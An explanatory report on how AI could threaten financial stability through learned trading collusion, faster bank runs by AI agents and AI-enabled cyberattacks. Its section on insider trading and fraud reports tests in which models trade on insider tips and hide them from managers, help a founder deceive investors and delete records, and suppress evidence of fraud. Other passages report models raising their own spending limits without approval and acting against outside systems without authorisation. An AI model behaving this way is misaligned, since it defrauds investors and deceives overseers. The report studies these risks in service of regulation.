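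When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to punish each other. If the price moved unusually far, suggesting that one of them had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two periods. This cost them both money, and they then became cautious again. They earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, or roughly three-quarters of the extra profit available to a cartel (a group of competitors acting as one monopolist). When the researchers deleted the previous price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

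When there was a lot of random trading, no one could detect cheating from the price, and the algorithms did not respond to the price at all. They still earned more than the competitive level, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns $2 on average, but luck adds or subtracts $20. If the first large order loses $18, the algorithm avoids large orders and seldom discovers that its estimate is wrong. If it earns $22, the algorithm keeps placing large orders until the estimate falls to its correct value. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and all the algorithms become too cautious. Each could earn more by trading more aggressively, but as a group they earn more because they are all too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the first route "artificial intelligence".

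Under both routes, when speculators colluded more, prices reflected less of what they knew and the market was less liquid. Algorithms that act as market makers may have a similar effect. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices, which investors pay when they trade, above the competitive level.

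### Would it happen outside a simulation?

One objection is that the algorithms need far too much practice. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, and Dou and colleagues' took between 20 million and 50 billion. An algorithm that traded once a second during American market hours would need more than three years to reach 20 million periods. But in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that a newer algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or a little over two trading days at the same speed. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Frick studied product prices, though, and financial markets are noisier.

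Firms can also shorten the wait by training algorithms in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But once deployed, an algorithm trained this way would have to collude with rivals it had never trained against. Most of the experiments don't test this, because they measure how algorithms that learned together behave toward each other.

The number of competitors is a more serious limit on collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. When one firm entered and left the market at random, punishments became mild and price cuts were often profitable. Dou and colleagues tested markets with up to nine speculators and found that collusion generally weakened as more were added. A large company's shares attract many more informed traders than that, so learned collusion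 seems more plausible in markets with a handful of dealers, such as those for some corporate bonds.

Critics also doubt that results from simple algorithms apply to more capable ones. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, noted that some earlier results did not hold when noise was added, and that collusion might be harder to sustain among algorithms that explore more. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested both simple learners and language models. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. High profits alone were not enough to count as collusion. The rival had to respond to the cheating, and the cheating had to be unprofitable.

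Their Q-learning algorithms passed this test for collusion in pricing. In trading, the algorithms limited their trades almost as much as a cartel would, but the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. This supports the artificial stupidity route. The evidence for the other route was weaker, because even in a market with very little noise, the rival's response was too small to make cheating unprofitable.

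The language models mostly did not collude. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, traded at about the competitive level. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also trained a very small model against copies of itself, and it learned to add a fixed markup and ignore its rival. When they trained it against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine of these training runs, two copies of the resulting model could sustain a cartel, though only against fairly large cuts. Nobody had rewarded the model for collusion. A firm could therefore create a colluding algorithm by accident if it trained the algorithm to cope with an aggressive competitor and then met another firm using the same model.

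Poor trading can look like collusion too. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents settled at competitive prices less reliably than markets of people, and treats collusion as only one possible reason. A regulator who saw prices above the competitive level would need something like Tran and Yu's test to tell whether collusion or poor trading was the cause.

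### Insider trading and fraud in tests

An AI agent can also break a rule it has been told about, as in the insider-trading experiment that Danielsson cites. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager in a simulated firm under pressure to perform. The model traded on an insider tip about a company, then left the tip out when it explained the trade to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

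The experiment became famous, but it is narrow and old. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark with more than 1,500 tests of deception, counts it as one task in one scenario. Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy at first failed to reproduce the trade. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, they report later getting most of the models in their tests to disregard basic financial ethics, though OpenAI's o1-preview seemed better guarded. They did not test whether the models would lie about doing so.

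Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, disputes that GPT-4 meant to deceive anyone. The researchers had supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. Shkolnikov compares the model to a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it, which would appear to deceive its manager a quarter of the time. A better test would check whether a model lies more when lying protects a profit than when it protects nothing. Whether the model meant to deceive matters for understanding and fixing it, but the investor on the other side of the trade loses the same amount either way.

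Tests of newer models involve fraud more often than insider trading, and their results are mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup. The founder asked it to tell investors that $180,000 was left to share out. The files showed that the company's lawyer had not approved the figure and that $35,000 had gone to the founder. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice to 11 investors, wrote a reply to a suspicious investor that omitted the payment to the founder, and removed that payment from the records. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it refused to send the notice, and in a third it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

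The founder asked for the cover-up, so GPT-5.5 obeyed too readily, whereas GPT-4 had acted against its firm's rules. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures, so one bad run is little evidence of how often GPT-5.5 would do this at work. But other models have behaved similarly. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario where a company would profit from hiding fraud and violence. Most chose to suppress the evidence, though some resisted. A bank could not safely assume that a newer model would follow the law under pressure, or even that the same model would behave the same way twice.

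### Why the law may not apply

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including in financial markets. Enforcers look for communication or other evidence of a shared plan. Algorithms that have learned to trade less aggressively leave no such evidence, so Dou and colleagues conclude that current law largely fails to address their collusion.

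Algorithms could also manipulate markets without being told to. In spoofing, a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept them. An algorithm rewarded only for profit could learn to raise the price just before it sells by placing large buy orders and quickly canceling them. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the firm had that intent, when perhaps nobody there knew about the tactic.

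The reasoning that language models write down is unreliable evidence of intent. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. A court that relied on such notes could find intent where there was no harmful conduct, and would miss collusion that a model didn't write about.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that there can be no collusion without an agreement and no wrongdoing without intent. That is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and artificial stupidity doesn't meet the stricter definition used by Calvano and colleagues either. But other investors lose just as much whatever the behavior is called, so the economic complaint remains.

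Lawmakers could base the rules on effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already does this in part, since its definition of manipulation includes orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. That definition would cover an algorithm that had learned to spoof, but probably not two algorithms that trade too little, because a fund doesn't mislead anyone by buying fewer shares than it could.

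A ban on algorithms that punish competition would target collusion more directly. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that authorities make certain pricing algorithms illegal and identify them by testing. Tran and Yu's method could serve as the test, but it needs a copy of the algorithm and a realistic copy of its market. It would also miss artificial stupidity, which involves no punishment. Limiting what algorithms can remember might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning flaw worse. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) suggests software that recognises when learning agents are heading towards collusion. The evidence comes from three agents playing a version of rock paper scissors, so a working market monitor is still a long way off.

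The most practical option may be to hold firms responsible for controlling their algorithms, regardless of intent. In 2013, Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had lacked adequate safeguards before its trading accident, and the SEC did not need to show that Knight meant to disrupt the market. A similar duty could require firms to test an agent for spoofing and insider trading before letting it trade. This duty would work less well against collusion, because each firm's algorithm might look harmless until it interacted with the others.

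### Could this make a market fail?

Learned collusion mainly moves money from some traders to others. In Dou and colleagues' market with little random trading, each speculator earned about 54 units, nearly all of it from the investors who ignored news. Collusion raised profits by about 10%, so it accounted for about five of those units, and the investors would have lost roughly 49 to each speculator without it. Collusion is unfair and makes prices less accurate, but the losses it causes build up slowly and do not force anyone to sell.

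Collusion could still make a crash worse if it left the market less liquid, because a fire sale would then push prices down further. Nobody has measured this effect. The simulated market has no leverage or margin calls, and Dou and colleagues leave bubbles and crashes to future research. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) suggests that collusion could also set off cascading failures and cites the 2010 flash crash as an example of the danger, though the official explanation of that crash does not involve collusion.

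Concealment is probably more dangerous than collusion. In 1995, Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed after one trader in Singapore hid losses that reached £827 million. The failure did not spread to other banks. An AI agent that hid losses from its managers could ruin a firm in the same way, and if many firms used the same model, hidden losses could build up at several of them at once.

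## Could AI agents make runs on banks and funds faster?

AI agents could probably make runs faster, because they can watch a bank constantly and move money without waiting for the customer to act. It is less clear whether they would start more runs. In simulations, the answer depends on the type of AI and on what each agent knows about the others.

### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 how a run can destroy a bank whose loans are good. Suppose 100 depositors each have $1 in a bank, which has lent the $100 to businesses. The loans will bring in $110 next year but would fetch only $80 if the bank sold them all today. Depositors can withdraw their $1 at any time, and those who wait until next year share whatever is left.

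If everyone waits, each depositor gets $1.10. If everyone asks for their money today, the first 80 get $1 each and the last 20 get nothing. Anyone who expects a run therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if they know the loans are good.

Waiting becomes worse than withdrawing long before the bank runs out of money. To pay 20 depositors, the bank must sell a quarter of its loans. The rest will bring in $82.50, or about $1.03 for each of the 80 depositors who waited. After 27 withdrawals, those who wait get slightly less than the $1 they could have withdrawn. Each depositor therefore has to guess whether at least 27 others will withdraw, while the others are making the same guess.

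The theory allows either outcome without predicting which will happen. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) points out that in the original model, even an event with no economic meaning can start a run if everyone sees it and expects the others to react. Supervisors cannot measure such a trigger in advance. Later models, including Danielsson and Uthemann's, give investors slightly different information, so that a threshold determines which outcome happens.

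Investment funds have a similar problem. Many let investors take their money out daily but hold bonds that are slow or costly to sell, so investors who leave early can pass the cost of selling on to those who stay.

### Silicon Valley Bank as a benchmark

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology startups, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March, before customers could withdraw most of that money.

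The two sums together came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Over a ten-hour day, $40 billion averages more than $1 million a second. By comparison, customers took $16.7 billion out of Washington Mutual over about ten days in 2008, before the largest bank failure in American history. The run on Silicon Valley Bank happened without AI agents, through phones, online banking and customers warning each other.

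However, the bank was unsound. The Federal Reserve (2023) called its failure a textbook case of mismanagement and described the bank as an outlier, partly because it relied so heavily on uninsured deposits. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. Rajan and Ruaño cite research that found run-like withdrawals at 22 banks that month. The research found that a small number of large depositors drove the withdrawals, and that banks with weak finances were more likely to experience them.

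Rajan and Ruaño also used a language model to simulate human depositors who could read each other's posts. Adding connections between a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even though the bank's finances were no worse. The simulation provides little direct evidence about AI agents, but agents that all monitor the same news and social media would be at least as well connected as these depositors.

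If runs took a few minutes instead of a day, officials would have less time to respond. In 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all its deposits and announced emergency lending for other banks. Officials would have no time to arrange such measures during a ten-minute run on a Tuesday morning.

### What AI agents would change

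Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). Until now, he said, customers have had to order each transfer. An agent could spot a better interest rate or a sign of instability and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to step in.

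Agents that look for better rates could cause a run on a bank that nobody is worried about. Suppose a bank has a million customers with $10,000 each, and 30% of them use agents that move their savings whenever another bank pays half a percentage point more. If a rival offered that rate, the agents could withdraw $3 billion. If the bank had only $2 billion in cash, it would have to borrow or sell assets quickly, and a loss on those sales could trigger more withdrawals by agents that watch for instability.

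Even a bank that kept its deposits would have to pay more interest on them. Many people leave savings in an account that pays 1% when they could earn 4% elsewhere, and banks profit from this. A bank that has funded long-term mortgages with cheap deposits could start losing money if agents forced it to match the best rate on offer.

Barr also said that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer authorised an AI agent "attempting to take actions in retail customer accounts", as CNA reports. Large banks already see such attempts, according to Infobae, whereas the run in minutes that Barr warned of is a forecast. He named no banks and gave no figures for the attempts.

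The two problems would make each other worse. An agent that logs in with a customer's password may look just like a thief who has stolen it. During a run, a bank that lets all transfers through may send money to thieves, including attackers who started the panic for that purpose. If it blocks transfers until it can check them, customers may conclude that it cannot pay.

Agents seem to move mostly small sums for now. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* cites a count of more than 138 million AI-triggered transactions on x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models. But in *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden expects the financial system to move quickly towards agents that transact for consumers and merchants.

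### How simulated AI investors decide whether to run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a study from Stanford University and European institutions, put AI investors into a game similar to Diamond and Dybvig's. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them can choose to redeem it, which means taking their money out early. An investor who redeems gets 1. An investor who stays gets

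2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

Here *W* is the number of other investors who redeem, and θ is the strength of the fund's investments, which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1. The 1.25 means the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. If θ is 0.6, staying earns 1.2 when nobody else redeems but 0.79 when all 29 others do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. In between, the better choice depends on how many others redeem.

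The researchers tested Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the collusion experiments, and DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. The Q-learning AI trained for 500,000 rounds. Thirty copies of R1 each received the same description of the game and decided separately.

| What investors face | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All redeem below about 0.56 and stay above it | Copies disagree between 0.5 and 0.77 |
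| Everyone knows θ, but the fund may pay nothing | Most redeem until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each sees a slightly different estimate of θ | Too many redeem if the estimates are noisy | Copies switch at about 0.57, as theory predicts |

In the second row, θ becomes the probability that the fund's investments pay off, and if they don't, those who stay get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so the change shouldn't matter to an investor who maximises average profit. But it led the Q-learning algorithms to redeem when staying would have paid more on average. If θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying earns 1.6 on average. Each time the fund pays nothing, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%, so five failures in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94. That is less than the certain 1 from redeeming, so the algorithm starts to redeem.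 It then seldom stays, so its estimate is seldom corrected. The chance of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but they become likely over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Slower learning only delayed the problem. A similar learning flaw made Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms too cautious, but that caution raised profits, whereas here everyone loses.

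The language model calculated the average payoff correctly, so the risk of getting nothing barely affected it. It had trouble predicting what the other copies would do. Some copies predicted that everyone would stay, some predicted that everyone would redeem, and others treated the two as equally likely. Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ solved this problem, because each copy then predicted that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below a threshold. Even then, when θ was between 0.5 and about 0.57, the copies tended to redeem although all of them would have earned more by staying.

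The wording of the instructions also affected how many copies redeemed. Fewer did when the researchers removed every mention of a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B". They suspect that training on human feedback makes language models more cautious when a question is about money.

The game doesn't unfold over time, so it shows which AI would run but not how fast. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested language models in a simulated run lasting 12 rounds, and its results are more worrying. In each round, 15 depositors decide whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they stayed. They can see the bank's condition in the previous round but cannot talk to each other. The bank failed in 27 of 35 simulations (77%).

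The bank failed every time with four of the seven models and survived every time with a DeepSeek model. Anand and colleagues' reassuring results for language models also come mainly from a DeepSeek model, so they may not apply to agents built on other companies' models.

Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either fail or survive, so the 77% is not a forecast for real banks. Their method may also exaggerate runs, because each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing and the computer then uses it to decide at random whether they withdraw. A depositor who reports only 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. About seven of 15 such depositors would leave, even though all of them strongly preferred to stay.

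### Could agents make runs less likely?

An agent could protect its owner before any trouble starts. A company with $2 million in one American bank has $1.75 million above the insurance limit, which gives it a good reason to run. An agent could spread the money over eight banks so that all of it is insured. Agents could also check a false rumour against a bank's published accounts, or move money gradually away from a bank that was taking too much risk. Gradual withdrawals in 2022 might have forced Silicon Valley Bank to change course months before it failed.

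This argument is convincing for households and small companies but weaker for the depositors who matter most in a fast run. The ten largest accounts at Silicon Valley Bank held $13.3 billion. Even if ten depositors each opened a fully insured account at all of the roughly 4,500 American banks, they could insure only about $11 billion between them.

Spreading deposits also gives banks more customers in common. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulations, this overlap helped distress spread between banks, even to healthier ones. An agent with accounts at eight banks can also move money between them immediately. If all the money is insured, the agent has little reason to move it in a panic, but may still move it for a better rate. Agents could therefore make runs by ordinary savers rarer and runs by large depositors faster.

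### What could stop a faster run?

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because nobody gains by going first if the government guarantees each of the 100 depositors their $1. It works however fast depositors can withdraw, because they know about the guarantee before the panic starts, but an AI agent would have to take the guarantee into account. One of Anand and colleagues' experiments suggests that even partial protection would help. When investors who stayed in a failed fund got 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the Q-learning algorithms stopped redeeming from funds strong enough to survive a full run. But insurance doesn't stop agents from moving money to get higher interest rates, and it usually excludes investment funds. Unlimited insurance would also extend moral hazard to the largest depositors.

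Banks hold liquidity buffers, which are cash and assets they can sell quickly, to give themselves time to respond to a run. International rules require large banks to hold enough to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Under the American version, banks can assume that as little as 3% of insured household deposits will leave in that time. This assumption reflects how slowly people have moved their savings in the past, and agents could make it obsolete. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that financial firms may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools. A bank could use that information to hold more cash against deposits that agents control. Still, no bank could hold enough cash to repay all its depositors without giving up most of its lending.

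Central bank lending can fill the gap. If the central bank lent the full $100 against the loans in the example, the bank could repay everyone without selling anything. In 2023, the Federal Reserve created an emergency lending programme on 12 March, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed. It offered loans of up to a year and had lent about $74 billion by 19 April, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog. A response that slow would come far too late in a run that lasted minutes. Money and Banking argues that backup lending must be widely available and automatic to prevent runs, and VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* also calls for lending that starts automatically.

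An automatic lender has no time to check whether a bank is sound. In 2016 Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed that banks pledge assets in advance and that the central bank decide in calm times how much it would lend against each of them. A bank's cash plus this guaranteed borrowing would have to cover all its deposits and other short-term debts. This seems the most promising approach for runs by AI agents, because the central bank would finish the slow work of valuing a bank's loans before a run began. The lending would have to be available at night and at weekends, because instant payments are.

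Limits on transfers could slow a run directly. In a presentation of their study, Anand and colleagues ask whether a "kill-switch" for AI agents would be a workable and sensible way to prevent panics. Such a switch could protect a sound bank, but it would also trap money that a company needed for wages. Fear of being trapped can also start a run, much as China's trading halts sped up selling in 2016. From that year, some American money market funds, which hold short-term debt, could block withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds close to that threshold, and regulators later abolished the rule.

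Funds could instead charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets. In Anand and colleagues' game, an investor who redeemed would then get 0.80 rather than 1, and those who stayed would lose nothing when others left, so nobody would need to guess what the others would do. The researchers have not tested this. In *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, co-author Sophia Kazinnik doubted that the two kinds of AI would respond to such a charge in the same way.

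Depositors could also agree in advance to stay. When Fu and colleagues let them form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate of the simulated institutions fell from 77% to 26%. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early commitments were important. Institutions survived 82% of the time when depositors had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, and 37% of the time when they had committed 10% or less. Real depositors would need a contract that still bound them during a panic, as a fixed-term deposit does.

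Barr asked for strict authentication of AI agents, the customer's explicit consent to each action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. Requiring consent to each transfer would slow a run to human speed, but it would also make agents much less convenient, so banks might require it only for large transfers. The limits would have to be built into the bank's systems, where an agent cannot change them. According to BTC-ECHO, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on one company's digital wallets without a person's approval.

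## Could a cyberattack or supplier failure stop banks from working?

A cyberattack or a failed supplier could stop many banks from working at once. Smaller incidents of both kinds have already happened, though none has caused a financial crisis. AI raises the risk because it makes software flaws quicker and cheaper to find. Banks therefore have to repair their systems faster, and hasty repairs can also cause outages.

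### How an outage becomes a financial problem

Suppose a bank's outgoing payments stop at 9 a.m. on a day when it owes other banks £3 billion and expects to receive about as much. By noon, a second bank that was counting on £400 million from the first has to borrow or delay its own payments, and a builder that banks with the first can't pay its staff. The first bank has made no bad loans and, because it is still receiving payments, holds more cash than it did at 9 a.m., but it is failing to meet its obligations. The longer this lasts, the more its customers and lenders will wonder whether it has financial problems as well as a computer fault.

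In November 2023, hackers disabled the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally, and it temporarily owed $9 billion, far more than its capital, to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled settlement. ICBC put in money to cover the debt, and the bond market kept working.

A central bank can also lend to cover such a gap, as long as the records are intact. In 1985, a software error stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers and collecting payment, but it still had to pay for the bonds that kept arriving. The Federal Reserve lent it about $23 billion overnight, and the bank repaid the loan once its computers worked again.

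Destroyed records would be much harder to deal with, because nobody could be sure who owed what. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, part of the British government's assessment of national risks, describes a worst case in which an attack hits one financial market infrastructure, a network such as a payment system that many firms use for their transactions. The attack overwrites data and disables the backup. The network is down for at least a week and works only partly for a few more weeks, and recovery could take months. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes a similar scenario from the latest National Risk Register. In that scenario, restoring the systems could take years, and people withdraw money on a large scale because they no longer trust their account balances.

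Such a run would differ from the one at Silicon Valley Bank because customers can't take money out of a bank that is offline. They would probably rush to withdraw when it reopened, or withdraw first from other banks that use the same systems. Deposit insurance would also calm them less, since an insurer has to know how much each customer had. Many American banks have prepared for this by joining Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme whose members save a copy of their account records every night in a common format, and keep it disconnected from their networks.

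### What Mythos changed

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Bank of England reports that by 22 May, Anthropic had used it to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source programs. These programs are free for anyone to use and form part of many banks' systems. By then, Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of the possible flaws to the programs' maintainers. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but the gap suggests checking and reporting flaws now takes much longer than finding them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in it in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

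The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed less than 11 minutes to solve a problem that took a human expert about 12 hours. The newest models it tested also completed both of its harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. Nobody was defending those networks, so the tests don't show that the models could break into a large bank unnoticed. But these models date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

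Some attacks may have no human attacker. During security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, AI models acted against outside organisations' systems without authorisation, according to The Record.

Officials reacted to Mythos within weeks. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the largest American banks to discuss it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described the meeting in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026), a speech the Fed published on 1 May. She said the model could help a bank find and fix its weaknesses, or help an attacker exploit them. She announced no new cyber rules, but said banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access to Mythos. Restricting access to such a model keeps it from criminals, but also from small banks that could use it to check their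 own systems.

In May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury asked British firms to consider AI-based defences that could react as fast as an AI attacker. In a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Claudia Buch, chair of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave banks until 31 October to submit plans for faster repairs, better detection of intruders and checks on suppliers. The letter went to 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Buch also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months so that bank staff could work on the repairs.

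### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and a fix to a shared open-source program protects everyone who installs it. For now, they also have easier access to the strongest models, because developers restrict these models or build safeguards into them. The Record reports that companies such as Microsoft have been issuing more fixes, but that by the end of August nobody had observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

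Officials still fear that attackers will benefit first, because defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a bank needed 20 days to fix it. The bank would finish ten days before attackers were ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the bank's to ten, the bank is exposed for nine days, even though it fixes the flaw twice as fast as before.

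The time the bank needs falls less because the bank has to confirm that the flaw is real, find every system that contains it, and test and install a repair without interrupting payments. Some of those systems may be decades old. The bank also has to deal with every serious flaw, including those in its suppliers' software, because an attacker needs only one that the bank has missed.

Restricted access may not protect banks for long either. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four to eight months, and that their safeguards are often easy to remove. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and December 2026.

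The Bank sets out three scenarios without giving probabilities. At best, defenders repair flaws as fast as attackers find them, and the main burden is constant repair work. At worst, unrepaired flaws pile up until attackers can use the same one against several firms at once, disrupting payments and trading. In between, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack still reaches many of them through a shared small supplier or telecoms company. This middle scenario seems the most likely, because the largest banks have money and expertise that a small software supplier lacks.

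### When repairs cause outages

The Bank expects more frequent repairs to cause more errors and disruption in every scenario. Suppose one repair in 1,000 causes a serious outage. A bank that installs 50 repairs a month would have one about every 20 months. If the number of repairs rose 20-fold, as Mozilla's bug fixes did, the bank would have a serious outage about every month, or more often if it tested each repair less carefully. The number of repairs that banks install will probably rise by less than that, because software companies often put hundreds of fixes into one update.

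A single faulty software update can crash computers at banks and many other organisations at once. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company whose software looks for intruders on its customers' computers, sent out an update meant to help the software recognise new threats. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one by one.

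Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Banks accounted for about $1.15 billion of this, or roughly a day and a half of the American banking industry's profits. At some banks, staff could not log in or customers could not use online services. The London Stock Exchange's news service failed, but trading continued, and no bank suffered a run.

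The financial damage stayed small partly because the main payment systems kept running, the cause was public within hours, and the update left bank records intact. The outage shows how fast a fault can spread, but a hostile attacker could do more damage by targeting the payment systems, hiding the cause and destroying data.

CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers' running machines at once. If it had started with 1% of them, it would probably have noticed the crashes and stopped, but the other 99% would have waited longer for the new protection. As AI makes attackers faster, that wait becomes riskier, and it becomes more tempting to skip the gradual rollout. The British government has since added "digital resilience failure" to its National Risk Register, drawing on lessons from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Defence Online (2026).

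### Bailey's letter to the G20

In an August 2026 letter, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), calls cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Bailey (2026) argues that these models may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, which could mean faster, more numerous and cheaper attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he adds that this could undermine confidence across the market, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

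Calling the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks "immediate" seems justified, because an attacker can use AI against a bank that has adopted none. Herding by AI traders and runs by AI agents would require many firms or customers to let AI make decisions for them, which few have done.

Bailey asks governments to support the safe release and use of advanced models as a priority (FSB, 2026). *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as saying that many countries have no system for managing this and that the risks "will not respect national borders". He asks banks and their technology suppliers to get better at finding and repairing flaws, and to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared system at once. Banks should also be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", by reinstalling everything on empty machines from clean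 copies.

His requests to banks are more likely to succeed than his request about AI models. The FSB coordinates national authorities but cannot compel them. Those authorities supervise banks, but they have little say over when a developer releases a model. The Bank of England is already considering whether to expect some firms to have bare-metal recovery or a "stand-in facility", a separate system that would provide a minimum level of service. A stand-in might process wages and card payments while engineers rebuilt everything else.

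### Many banks, few suppliers

Most large banks rent some of their computing from cloud providers. Suppose a bank's own data centre fails for ten hours a year and a cloud provider's fails for two. The bank and its customers are better off with the cloud. But if 30 banks choose the same provider, they all fail during the same two hours, and a customer whose card stops working can't switch to a card from another of the 30. No bank has a reason to consider this harm when it picks a supplier, so the harm is an externality.

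Supplier failure has already done this on a small scale. In October 2025, a cloud outage at Amazon Web Services affected numerous financial firms. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how heavily British finance depends on a few providers. In the EU, outside suppliers cause a third of financial firms' technology failures, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

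AI can add to banks' dependence on shared suppliers. Two banks might buy fraud-detection software from different companies without knowing that both products run on the same language model. Banks may also come to rely on a handful of AI developers for their cyber defences, which the Bank of England considers a possible new source of concentration. If one of those developers had an outage during a wave of attacks, many banks would lose part of their protection.

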